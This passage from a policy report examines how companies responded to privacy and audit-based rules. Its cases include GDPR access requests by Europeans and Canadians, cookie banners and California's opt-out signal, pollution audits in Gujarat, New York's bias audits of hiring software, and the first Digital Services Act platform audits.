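| Canada | Social media | 1 of 11 (9%) | 5 of 21 (24%) |
| Canada | Airlines | – | 9 of 23 (39%) |
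| Europe | Social media | 5 of 28 (18%) | 5 of 17 (29%) |
| Europe | Airlines | 4 of 9 (44%) | 8 of 15 (53%) |

In 2018 companies treated Europeans and Canadians much alike. Of the 20 companies that received requests from both, 12 sent the same or very similar answers. Of the other eight, four were more helpful to the European and four to the Canadian. Cathay Pacific mentioned the GDPR only in its letter to the European but gave both groups the same data.

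Firms that treated people inside and outside Europe alike often treated both poorly. Firms left about a third of requests unanswered, and a full answer typically took 62 days, although the law allows about one month. One participant got data from United Airlines only after trying a web form, a phone line and a dead email address, then posting a letter to its American headquarters.

The evidence that Canadians' treatment improved because of the GDPR is weaker. Mahieu and colleagues' statistical model, which adjusted for industry, company location and the requester's persistence, gave an 82% probability that answers had improved where EU law did not apply. The best estimate was a 137% rise in the odds of a helpful answer, which would turn a 27% chance into about 47%. But the only Canadian data from 2013 come from 11 requests to social media companies. If nothing had changed, a gap at least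 as large as the one between 1 of 11 and 5 of 21 would still appear by chance about three times in ten.

The companies could also have improved for other reasons during the five years. Many social media companies now offered tools for downloading one's data, which the researchers say may be a key reason for the better results. Mahieu and colleagues reply that answers improved about as much where EU law applied as where it didn't, so anyone who denies that the GDPR helped Canadians must also deny that it helped Europeans. That reply isn't decisive, because a general improvement in technology would also help both groups equally.

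Canadian law already gave people a right to see their data, and it covered every company in the study. Any improvement was therefore better compliance with Canada's own law, and it doesn't show whether companies would answer people in countries without such a right. Mahieu and colleagues think the threat of enforcement made the difference, since the GDPR barely changed the right of access but made ignoring it far more expensive in Europe. Canada's privacy commissioner could not impose fines, and no company had ever paid one for breaking the Canadian law.

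### Facebook's promise and its terms

On 17 April 2018 Facebook announced that it was offering new privacy protections to everyone, wherever they lived. Until around that time, its users in Africa, Asia, Australia and the Middle East had contracts with its Irish subsidiary. A company in the EU must follow the GDPR for its users everywhere, so these users stood to gain the law's protection when it took effect on 25 May. Before that date, Facebook replaced the Irish company with an American one in their terms. Frankenreiter reports that some commentators saw this as a way to avoid enforcement over users outside Europe.

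A company can offer everyone the same privacy controls without accepting the same liability to everyone. If Facebook showed a user in Spain and a user in Kenya the same settings and then ignored both users' choices, the Spanish user could sue for damages under the GDPR or complain to a data protection authority. The authority could impose a fine of up to 4% of turnover, which Mahieu and colleagues put at around €2 billion for Facebook. The Kenyan user would have neither option under EU law once the American company was the provider.

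Even the privacy controls differed by region. Facebook said in April 2018 that it would use face recognition only if users had turned it on. People in the EU did have to opt in, but according to a later US government complaint, the feature was already on for many Americans. This allegation was part of the case that Facebook settled with the Federal Trade Commission for $5 billion in 2019.

That sum is more than twice the maximum GDPR fine, although the settlement also covered other conduct. But this kind of liability depends on what a company has promised, so a company can reduce its risk by promising less. Airbnb's American policy of April 2018 said that any user could ask it to erase their data. In January 2019 Airbnb changed the policy to say that people could do so "in certain jurisdictions".

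### Which route the evidence supports

The cost of keeping separate policies for different regions explains part of the pattern. Writing a second version takes lawyers' time, and firms widely gave people outside Europe the same descriptions of their practices, but were more selective about extending rights that people could use. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis consider their results consistent with this explanation. They found no sign that firms extended the GDPR's terms for fear of penalties if a European fell under the American policy.

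They also found that the GDPR's protections spread more among firms with a physical presence in the EU, and suggest that compliance staff in Europe pass on norms and expertise to American colleagues. Another possible explanation is that having a European office makes the GDPR more likely to cover some of a firm's business with people elsewhere.

Frankenreiter tested the cost explanation more directly, using the 70 American sites that had strengthened their protections. If that explanation were right, small sites and sites with many European visitors would be the most likely to treat everyone alike. But the European share of visitors made no detectable difference, and larger sites were more likely to give Americans the same rights. For an online shop with a tenth of its visitors in the EU, the predicted chance of equal treatment rose from about 24% at 22 million monthly visitors to 40% at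 113 million.

This is good evidence that most sites could separate their users without much trouble. Cost may still matter, because a large company may find it cheaper to extend a right than to restrict it. Mahieu and colleagues note that once a company has automated its answers to access requests, each further answer costs almost nothing, whereas a company that answers by hand pays staff every time. A big service with a download tool would therefore gain little by withholding it from Americans.

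Voluntary adoption fits some of the results better. A dating or adult site with 22 million monthly visitors had a predicted 81% chance of giving everyone the same rights, compared with 24% for the online shop. Customers of such sites have obvious reasons to care about privacy, and nothing suggests that the sites find it harder to separate their users. Frankenreiter also suggests that the largest companies may have wanted to persuade American politicians that a new law was unnecessary. Airbnb later withdrew a protection it had promised everyone. These studies can't show how many other companies have since done the same, because their data, apart from Marotta-Wurgler and Davis's, end in 2019 or earlier.

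The remaining way for people outside Europe to get these protections is for their governments to copy the law. The EU encourages this by restricting transfers of personal data to countries whose protection it does not consider "adequate". According to Mahieu and colleagues, Canada drafted its law with the aim of being judged adequate, and the EU approved it in 2001. Yet 12 years later, only one of 11 requests from Canadians to social media companies got a helpful answer.

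Canadians could cite a legal right that Americans in most states lacked, but a copied law without a credible penalty did not reliably change what companies did. Switzerland brought its privacy law into line with the GDPR in 2023, and *Automated Boilerplate* (2025), a study of Swiss privacy policies, notes that there is little evidence on the effects of national laws copied from the EU.

None of the four studies could observe what companies do with data once they have it. A researcher who records a website's connections cannot tell whether the company later combines the data with other records or sells it. Mahieu and colleagues found most policies and answers too vague to show whether companies had changed how they use data. They mention one visible change, at the *New York Times*, which stopped targeting advertisements by people's behaviour, but only for its European readers.

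Frankenreiter asked privacy professionals whether companies whose policies reserved rights for Europeans gave those rights to other people anyway, and all of them dismissed the idea. Mahieu and colleagues recommend more such interviews, particularly with data protection officers. These officers oversee a company's compliance with the GDPR, so they are in a position to know whether it handles Europeans' data separately from everyone else's.

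## Cookie banners and opt-out signals: whether compliance reduced tracking

Researchers can test a cookie banner by clicking "reject" and checking whether the site complies. Early audits found that many banners were compliance theater. Refusing has since become easier, and in early 2025 popular sites contacted just over a third as many trackers when opened in Germany as when opened in California.

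### How a consent banner should work

Websites show cookie banners because of two EU laws. The ePrivacy Directive requires a site to get consent before it stores or reads anything on a visitor's device that the service doesn't strictly need. The GDPR defines what counts as consent.

The site should not set advertising cookies or load trackers until the visitor chooses. It breaks this rule if it loads trackers along with the banner or treats scrolling as agreement.

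Refusing cookies must be as easy as accepting them, and the site may not tick boxes in advance. A site can appear to comply while putting "accept" on the first screen and "refuse" two screens later.

The site must then act on the answer and pass it to the advertising firms whose code runs on the page. In 2018 the trade body IAB Europe published a common format for this, the *consent string*, which encodes the purposes and companies the visitor has agreed to. Visitors can't see this step, so it is the easiest to fake. The banner's software may record "yes" after a refusal, the site may never send the string, or an advertising firm may ignore it.

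Many site owners get their cookie banner software from vendors called *consent management platforms*, such as OneTrust and Cookiebot. The software supplies the banner, stores the visitor's answer and can block trackers.

### What the early audits found

*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined 680 popular British sites that used the five leading consent-banner vendors in September 2019. Only 11.8% of the sites met the study's three minimum conditions: consent by a clear action, refusal in no more clicks than acceptance, and no pre-ticked boxes. Half had no "reject all" button, and 17% treated visiting the site as consent.

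Sites had a commercial reason for these designs. In an experiment with 40 people in the United States, Nouwens and colleagues added consent pop-ups to the pages participants visited. Removing "reject all" from the first screen raised the consent rate by 22 to 23 percentage points.

*Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?* (Matte, Bielova and Santos, 2019) examined the consent strings in which sites record visitors' choices. Of 1,426 European sites that used the IAB format, 141 recorded consent before the visitor had done anything. When the researchers refused consent on 508 sites, 27 recorded full consent anyway.

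They also counted requests to trackers on those 508 sites. The average was 22.5 before any choice, 28.8 after a refusal and 39.6 after acceptance. Refusing led to about 27% fewer tracker requests than accepting, but more than ignoring the banner. Matte and colleagues suspect that some advertising code ran only after the user answered, whether the answer was yes or no.

### More reject buttons

Banners have improved since then. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) used archived pages to follow 2,479 European sites that had a banner throughout 2018–2024. The share offering both "accept" and "reject" rose from 2.9% to 30.7%. The study's automated tool missed some banners and buttons, so the trend is more reliable than the percentages themselves.

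Regulators probably caused part of the rise. At the end of 2021 the French data protection authority penalised Google and Meta for making cookies harder to refuse than to accept, and reject buttons spread quickly in France over the following months. They had not spread quickly after the authority published its recommendations in 2020, or when the grace period for following them ended in 2021. Across 23 countries, however, reject buttons were more closely correlated with published guidance (0.62) than with the number of enforcement cases (0.42). One of the researchers works for the French authority, but the French figures could also reflect badly on it, since its guidance alone seems to have achieved little.

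Rejecting cookies does not always stop sites from using them. *Navigating Cookie Consent Violations Across the Globe* (2025) describes an automated test that rejected cookies on the same popular sites from eight places in October 2024. In each place, between 81% and 88% of sites still used at least one rejected cookie. These figures may overstate the problem, because a site was counted even if it used only one rejected cookie in ten rounds of visits.

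After a refusal, sites set an average of 8.9 third-party cookies for a visitor in Ireland, 20.3 in California and 29.0 in Michigan, which has no comparable privacy law. Refusals in Ireland were often incomplete, but visitors there still received less than a third as many of these cookies as visitors in Michigan.

### The same sites in ten countries

*Global Web, Local Privacy?* (Yu, Yin and Zimmeck, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. In January 2025, the researchers opened 525 globally popular sites from servers in ten countries, along with 525 locally popular sites in each country except the United States. They watched each site for a minute without clicking anything and counted its connections to known advertising, analytics and social media trackers. The table covers the 420 global sites that loaded in all ten countries. The figure for the group of six is calculated from the study's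 averages and does not appear in the study itself.

| Visitor's location | Rule on tracking | Researchers' rating of enforcement | Average tracker connections per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Needs consent | High | 4.2 |
| Spain | Needs consent | High | 5.3 |
| Brazil, Canada, India, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea | Needs consent, except in Canada | Low or medium | About 9.1 |
| Australia | Allowed until the person objects | Medium | 11.2 |
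| California | Allowed until the person objects | Medium | 11.7 |

Because the sites were the same, differences in the kinds of site people visit can't explain these gaps. *RegTrack* (2026), another multi-country test, also found much less tracking before consent on visits from France, Germany and Ireland than on visits from Ohio or India.

Most of the 420 sites followed one of three strategies: 119 (28%) showed a banner in all ten countries, 97 showed none anywhere, and 112 showed one in only two or three countries. Of the 72 sites with banners in exactly two countries, 68 showed them in Germany and Spain. Yu and colleagues interpret the 28% as a moderate Brussels effect, but conclude that EU law works mainly as a "Brussels shield" that protects people in Europe.

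Even the 28% may overstate the effect, because a site can show a banner without blocking any trackers. On a sample of 36 global sites, visitors in Germany who ignored the banner got 48.5% fewer tracker connections than those who accepted. In California the difference was only 21.1%. The sample is small, but it suggests that banners spread more widely than actual limits on tracking, much as companies copied the GDPR's wording more readily than they adopted its rights.

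The study attributes the differences between countries to enforcement. South Korea, like the EU, requires consent in advance, yet 76% of its locally popular sites contacted trackers and only 1.8% showed a banner. The explanation is plausible but hard to test with these data, because the researchers assigned the enforcement ratings themselves and the only two countries rated "high" are in the EU, so they share much besides active regulators.

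Help Net Security's *GDPR works, but only where someone enforces it* goes further and concludes that a privacy law without active regulators is close to no law at all. The study can't show this, because every place in it had a privacy law. The cookie counts from 2024 suggest otherwise. Singapore and South Africa, which Yu and colleagues rate low on enforcement, had about 20 third-party cookies per site after visitors refused cookies, versus 29 in Michigan. Part of that gap may exist because American visitors are worth more to advertisers.

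### The role of the software vendors

A few vendors supply much of the consent software. In the ten-country study, 23.6% of visits to the global sites involved a connection to OneTrust's location service. Such a service lets a site show one banner to visitors in Germany and a different one, or none, to visitors in Australia. Vendors also sell ready-made settings for each region's law, so sites can treat regions differently with less work.

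Help Net Security infers that vendors' decisions largely determine whether banners comply, but Dimova and colleagues found that vendors have less influence than that. In 2024, 55% of Cookiebot's banners and 49% of OneTrust's had a reject button, so customers of the same vendor made opposite choices. On sites without a detected vendor, 27% of banners had one. Reject buttons also spread at similar times on sites with and without vendors, which suggests that site owners were responding to regulators and complaints. In 2021 the campaign group noyb complained about 500 sites that used OneTrust, and 42% of them had fixed their problems by August.

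The vendors could probably do more. If one of them stopped offering banners without a reject button, thousands of sites would have to change at once. None of the major vendors had done so by 2024.

### California's opt-out signal

The California Consumer Privacy Act, passed in 2018, lets companies sell or share personal data until the person objects. Objecting to every site separately would take too long, so the state requires companies to obey Global Privacy Control (GPC), a browser setting that attaches a "do not sell or share" signal to every request. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of web tracking, an earlier signal called Do Not Track was in every major browser but failed because no law required companies to obey it.

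In *One String to Rule Them All*, Aziz and Wilson (2026) tested compliance on 7,896 popular sites from Californian addresses in late 2025. About a fifth of the sites used one of the ad industry's two American consent strings, so the researchers could check whether those sites had registered the opt-out signal. Of the sites with the older string, 46.6% had registered it, as had 47.2% of those with the newer one. In *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*, Hausladen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had found a rate of only 15% for the newer string in April 2024. The two samples differ, but the increase is large.

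Registering an opt-out did not always reduce tracking. Aziz and Wilson counted tracking pixels, invisible images that report a visit to another company. After an opt-out, 57% to 64% of sites loaded fewer pixels, depending on the opt-out method, but only 5% to 7% stopped loading them. When the researchers did not opt out, 82.7% of advertising firms never received a consent string, the code that records a user's privacy choices.

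These figures don't prove that most of the firms broke the law. California lets a site keep sending data to a contractor if their contract bars the contractor from using the data for its own business, but these contracts are private. An advertising firm could also read the GPC signal directly from the browser's request, and outsiders can't see what its servers do next. Consumer Reports' *Mixed Signals* checked instead for targeted advertisements and found that 12 of 40 retailers appeared to show them to testers on other sites despite the signal.

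A 2026 audit by the company webXray found that most popular sites still tracked people who had opted out. It also found that banners certified by Google did not stop Google from setting cookies, according to Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured*. WebXray sells its tool to lawyers looking for privacy violations, so it benefits from finding many.

### Fines and orders in 2025 and 2026

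In September 2025, California's privacy agency, CalPrivacy, and the attorneys general of California, Colorado and Connecticut announced a joint investigation of companies that ignore GPC (Frankfurt Kurnit, *Joint State Action Raises Stakes for Global Privacy Control Compliance*, 2025). Later that month, CalPrivacy fined a national retailer $1.35 million, partly for failing to recognise the signal (LexBlog, 2025).

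In February 2026 Disney and ABC agreed to pay $2.75 million, then the largest settlement under the law (Koley Jessen, *Lessons for Businesses From 2026's First California Privacy Enforcement Actions*, 2026). The attorney general wanted an opt-out to work across all of a customer's devices and services (Cooley, *A Tale as Old as 2020*, 2026). In March the agency announced action against Ford over its opt-out process. It also announced a $1.1 million fine for PlayOn Sports, which streams school sports.

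These sums are small for a company of Disney's size, and ignoring opt-outs could still be profitable if the fine were the only consequence. The fines also can't explain the improvement that Aziz and Wilson measured, because they tested GPC in August 2025, before the joint investigation. Earlier cases may have contributed, such as that of the cosmetics chain Sephora, which paid $1.2 million in 2022 after ignoring the signal.

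Some of the violations regulators found were compliance theater. The most common, according to the law firm InfoLawGroup in *California Privacy Enforcement*, was an opt-out link or form that looked right but was not connected to the site's trackers. Since January 2026, sites have also had to confirm to visitors that they honoured their opt-out signals. Grigsby (2026), a web designer, complains in *GPC Opt Out* that many banners make this confirmation thoroughly confusing. Alston & Bird (2026) report that CalPrivacy voted in August to begin writing more detailed rules on opt-out signals.

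### Visitors from other states

Companies could honour the signal for everyone, since browsers send it in the same form from every state, but some apparently pay for location data to avoid doing so. On 3 August 2026, Senator Ron Wyden wrote to regulators in ten states whose laws recognise such signals, including California, Colorado and Texas. According to Orrick's (2026) summary of the letter, many companies look up a visitor's location in commercial databases and ignore the signal if it appears to come from somewhere that doesn't require them to honour it. The databases are often wrong, and a Californian student or soldier who is out of state can also lose the protection. The letter has no legal force and includes no estimate of how common the practice is.

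Aziz and Wilson tested only from California, so their results can't settle that either. Tran, Mehrotra and colleagues (2024) found in *Measuring Compliance with the California Consumer Privacy Act Over Space and Time* that some sites showed California's opt-out link in every state they examined, but that many sites subject to the law offered no way to opt out. Showing the link everywhere costs little, but each opt-out a company honours loses it advertising revenue. Looking up a visitor's location is cheap, so a company that cares only about money has good reason to honour opt-outs only where the law requires it.

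### Paperwork or influence

Legal scholars disagree about whether privacy compliance changes what companies do. Ari Waldman argued in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) that compliance staff and outside vendors turn legal duties into policies, assessments and audit trails, which regulators and courts come to accept as compliance. Lauren Edelman had found the same pattern in civil rights law.

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), based on interviews with leading American chief privacy officers. The Federal Trade Commission actively used its vague mandate to stop unfair and deceptive practices. Companies could not tell exactly what it would punish next, so they gave privacy officers real influence over business decisions instead of a checklist to follow.

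The disagreement comes partly from whom the researchers interviewed. For *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), Waldman interviewed engineers and others who build products, and found that the privacy officers' ideas seldom reached them. A privacy officer can be influential within a company even if its engineers never hear from that person.

The disconnected opt-out forms and the banners that recorded consent after a refusal fit Waldman's account well. The large difference in tracking between Germany and California fits it less well, because empty paperwork would not have reduced the number of trackers. California's regulators have also refused to accept some of the industry's structures as compliance. The state's privacy agency ruled that it was not enough for PlayOn to send people to opt-out tools run by advertising associations, according to JD Supra's *CalPrivacy Fines PlayOn Sports $1.1M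 for CCPA Opt-Out and Notice Violations* (2026).

The French case suggests that Bamberger and Mulligan were right to stress active regulators, but the measurements offer little support for vague law. Reject buttons spread in France after the authority punished two companies for a specific fault visible to anyone on the screen. Bamberger and Mulligan's 2015 book comparing five countries found privacy officers most influential in Germany and the United States. Ten years later, those two countries were at opposite ends of the tracking table. The book's interviews predate the GDPR, so this is an imperfect test, but influential privacy officers evidently did not keep tracking low where the law allowed it by default.

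## Rules that require a plan or an audit: factories, hiring software and online platforms

Regulators can check a company's privacy paperwork by loading its website and counting the trackers. Many other risks are harder to check, so legislators require the firm to assess itself, write a plan or hire an auditor. Most rules for frontier AI take this form. Such rules can spread real safeguards abroad only if they produce them at home, where their record is mixed. American factories that had to write plans reported lower toxic releases, while auditors in India made up many of their readings.

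### Factories that had to plan

In the 1990s, 14 American states required factories to write pollution-prevention plans. In Massachusetts, for example, a plant must work out where it uses toxic chemicals and consider ways to use less, but it doesn't have to adopt any of them.

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, followed about 31,000 manufacturing plants over time, some with a planning duty and some without. The comparison has this form:

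effect of planning = change in releases at plants with the duty − change at plants without it

If releases fell by 30% in the first group and by 20% in the second, the estimated effect of planning would be a reduction of 10 percentage points. Subtracting the second group's change removes the effect of anything that affected factories nationwide, such as a recession or a new federal rule.

Plants that were required to have a plan cut their total toxic releases more than other plants did. They were also more likely to practise *source reduction*, which means using less of a chemical instead of treating the waste.

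The effect faded after several years. A plausible reason is that managers find the cheap savings when they write the first plan, such as keeping solvent from evaporating. Once they have made those fixes, they find less when they write the next one, and nothing obliges them to pay for more expensive changes.

A bigger problem is that the plants supplied the data themselves. Each year they report their releases to a federal register, the Toxics Release Inventory, and they are allowed to estimate the amounts. A plant that has just written a plan may report different amounts only because it has changed how it estimates them.

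Plants also report on a chemical only if they handle more than a set amount. Suppose the threshold is 10,000 pounds a year and a plant cuts its use from 10,500 pounds to 9,900. It stops reporting, and its releases of that chemical seem to fall to zero although it uses only 6% less. Bennear, then publishing as Lori Snyder, had examined such thresholds in a paper for an EPA workshop. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a separate study of pollution-prevention plans, adds that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the reported figures.

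Some of the fall was probably real, because plants also reported specific changes to their processes, which are harder to invent than a lower estimate. But nobody went to the plants to measure how much of it was real.

### How Gujarat's auditors reported pollution

In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers did take their own measurements. Farmers there went to court in 1995 because factories were dumping waste into an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). The High Court ordered yearly outside audits of plants with high pollution potential. The auditor visits each plant three times a year, samples the waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator.

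Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The scheme's formal safeguards required audit teams to have technical qualifications, barred an audit firm from keeping a client for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator strike off any auditor who filed false reports. Yet plants paid about $480 on average for an audit that cost roughly $800 to carry out properly at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

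Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They randomly put about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat under new rules for two years. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat $900 from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.

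In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. For each pollutant, the researchers calculated

gap = (auditor's reading − re-check reading) ÷ standard deviation of the re-check readings

and combined the gaps into one score per auditor. The more accurate half earned $1,050 an audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also re-checked plants that still chose their own auditors. Those auditors had reported that 93% of the plants met the limit for particles in chimney gas. According to the re-checks, 59% exceeded it. The auditors had mostly written down numbers slightly below the limit:

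| Particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that chose their auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Plants with an assigned auditor | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors chosen by the plants falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut that rate by 80%. Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firms reported more pollution at plants that had not hired them. So the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

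The experiment can't show how much each part of the package contributed, because every plant in the reformed group got all of it. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped.

### What the plants did when auditors told the truth

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants and found it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at those under the new rules. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the economists' own research network, reports a 28% cut in air and water pollutants. Most of the cut was in water pollutants, and the fall in air pollutants alone was too small to distinguish from zero. A few extremely dirty plants also affect the estimated reduction, which shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% of readings are capped.

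The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Only the dirtiest plants cleaned up, because the regulator rarely imposed severe penalties for smaller violations. When its own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its actions were closure notices or orders to cut off the plant's power. For readings less than 50% over the limit, under 10% were. Duflo and colleagues conclude that plants responded to honest audits when accurate readings exposed them to a serious penalty.

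Around 30% of plants filed no audit in a given year, and the reform did not change that. The study lasted only two years, and the colleges' staff might have begun to collude with auditors if the system had continued. The study still provides much better evidence than the American plans do, because the economists assigned the rules at random and paid someone else to measure the pollution.

Gujarat adopted part of the package in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed fee. But 3ie found that the regulator had still not introduced on-site re-checks by 2019. A former official said it had adopted only the "practicable" suggestions. This may be a serious omission. Duflo and colleagues warn that side payments can easily undermine higher fees if there are no re-checks, since an assigned auditor can take both the fee and a bribe. The evidence for Gujarat's success therefore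 comes from a test of a stronger system than the one the state adopted.

Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered similar reforms and kept their existing rules, under which factories certify their own compliance.

### New York's bias audits for hiring software

In July 2023, New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" must have an independent auditor test it every year for differences by sex and race. They must post the results online and tell applicants about the tool. For each group, the auditor calculates

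impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law.

The city also left much of the audit method unspecified. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that auditors largely decide how to get access to the software, which evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

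Employers have even more freedom to decide whether the law applies to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, weighs that output more than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two companies can therefore use the same software, and only the one that gives the score more weight needs an audit. The law firm Fisher Phillips, in *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*, notes that employers can properly treat themselves as exempt if human managers play the main part in the decision. Applicants can't see how much weight a manager gave to a score.

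For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for a job. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer in autumn 2023. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, and only 11 employers had posted both.

These numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law. An employer without an audit may use no such tool, may have decided its tool is exempt, or may be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning outsiders can count the firms that comply but can't tell which of the others are required to. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

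The published results look suspiciously good, with only 9 of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

An employer with a bad audit result has a reason not to post it. The fine for not posting is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 a year for a single continuing violation, whereas a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case. The posted audits therefore probably understate the bias in hiring software in general.

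The law did change some employers' conduct. One told the researchers that it used such tools, but not for jobs in New York, and Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found others that avoided them altogether. It is unclear whether applicants benefited, because no law requires employers to publish the same ratios for human recruiters.

### One violation or seventeen

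The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. But applicants who see neither a notice nor an audit have no reason to suspect that software rejected them, so the worst violations are the least likely to produce a complaint.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of the law's first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance checks. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the department found one possible violation among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 among the same companies.

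According to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits, which is the problem Wright and colleagues had described. But the law's loopholes don't seem to explain everything, since more careful officials found 17 problems instead of 1 under the same law.

The department agreed to adopt most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees but doesn't close the exemption.

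### The first audits of online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has much larger penalties, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year, these companies must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections and children. They must act to reduce those risks and pay an independent auditor to check their compliance with the law.

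The first reports appeared in late 2024. According to Lawfare, they ran to thousands of pages and had few readers outside expert circles. Companies typically listed risks, scored how likely and how severe each one was, and described what they were doing about it. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) found that most of the assessments and audits did not adequately examine how a platform's own design creates risk. They also included so little about the data and methods behind their conclusions that readers could not check whether a company was right to consider a risk under control.

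The audits should have filled that gap. Holznagel (2025) read most of the reports from 19 providers for *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*. Three of the "Big Four" accounting firms audited seven of the eight social media platforms, and they often avoided the most important questions.

Ernst & Young (EY), for example, gave no conclusion on Facebook's compliance with 14 provisions, including the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. It said the European Commission was investigating Facebook and might later find evidence that contradicted its conclusions. Holznagel finds no legal basis for withholding a conclusion for this reason and argues that a duty under investigation needs an audit more than others do.

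Where EY did reach a conclusion on Facebook, it mostly used the law's wording as its test and relied on definitions from Facebook's owner, Meta, for unclear terms. Under their contract, EY would not give legal interpretations. The DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post obviously illegal content. Facebook set the threshold at seven violations in a year, after which it blocked the user for 24 hours. An auditor who accepts that definition can check whether Facebook follows its own policy but can't conclude that the policy is too weak.

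The auditors also did little testing. EY reported inspecting one submission to check that Facebook confirms receipt of users' complaints about illegal content. The algorithms that choose what people see may be the largest source of systemic risk, but all three accounting firms stated that they offered no opinion on the algorithms' design or operation.

X's auditor, FTI Consulting, audited X's risk assessments even though the Commission was investigating them too, which shows that an investigation need not stop an audit. FTI wrote that it "has not seen evidence" that X had carried out the assessments robustly and effectively. It also ran readability tests on X's terms of service. FTI's longer list of faults doesn't prove that it was the better auditor, because, as Holznagel acknowledges, X may have complied less than its competitors.

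Platforms choose and pay their own auditors, as factories in Gujarat did before the reform. The DSA adds some protection by banning fees that depend on the result and requiring a change of auditor after ten years. Nobody has rechecked a random sample of these audits, so there is no figure comparable to Gujarat's 29%. The published reports suggest a different problem from the false numbers in Gujarat, because the platforms' auditors mostly declined to judge.

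### What regulators did with the reports

The Commission and national authorities spent a year searching the reports for the most common risks, according to Scott (2025) in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*. Their overview also lists companies' countermeasures, such as software that detects emojis used as code for selling drugs. It leaves most of the evidence on whether such measures work to later editions, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Digital Services Act report lays out landscape of systemic risks online*. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) argues that regulators must examine companies' assessments more critically and use outside research.

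The clearest design change came before any of these reports. In April 2024, TikTok launched TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded users for watching videos, in France and Spain. The DSA requires a risk assessment before a platform introduces a feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks, and TikTok had not submitted one. The Commission opened a case and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok withdrew them within days and in August made a binding commitment not to bring them back in the EU.

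In December 2025 the Commission imposed its first DSA fine, €120 million against X, for misleading blue checkmarks, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles for researchers who wanted data. The fine enforced specific requirements rather than the duty to assess risk, and outsiders can see whether a platform meets them.

### When a plan or an audit has consequences

Gujarat's regulator was already punishing polluters before the experiment, and had cut off power or water at about one in ten of the plants in the preceding year. But it lacked accurate readings, and once auditors supplied them, the plants at greatest risk of punishment cleaned up. New York has the opposite problem, because even an accurate audit can't show that a hiring tool is too biased to use when the city sets no minimum ratio. Better auditors would change little there unless the city set one or applicants used the results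 in court.

Who interprets the rule also matters. New York's employers can judge their own hiring tools exempt, and Facebook supplied the definitions that its auditor applied. Gujarat's plants had no such freedom to redefine the particle limit. TikTok also had less room for interpretation, because it had launched a product and could not produce the assessment required beforehand. When an assessment is due before launch, the regulator knows when to ask for it and has a product to stop if the company doesn't have one.

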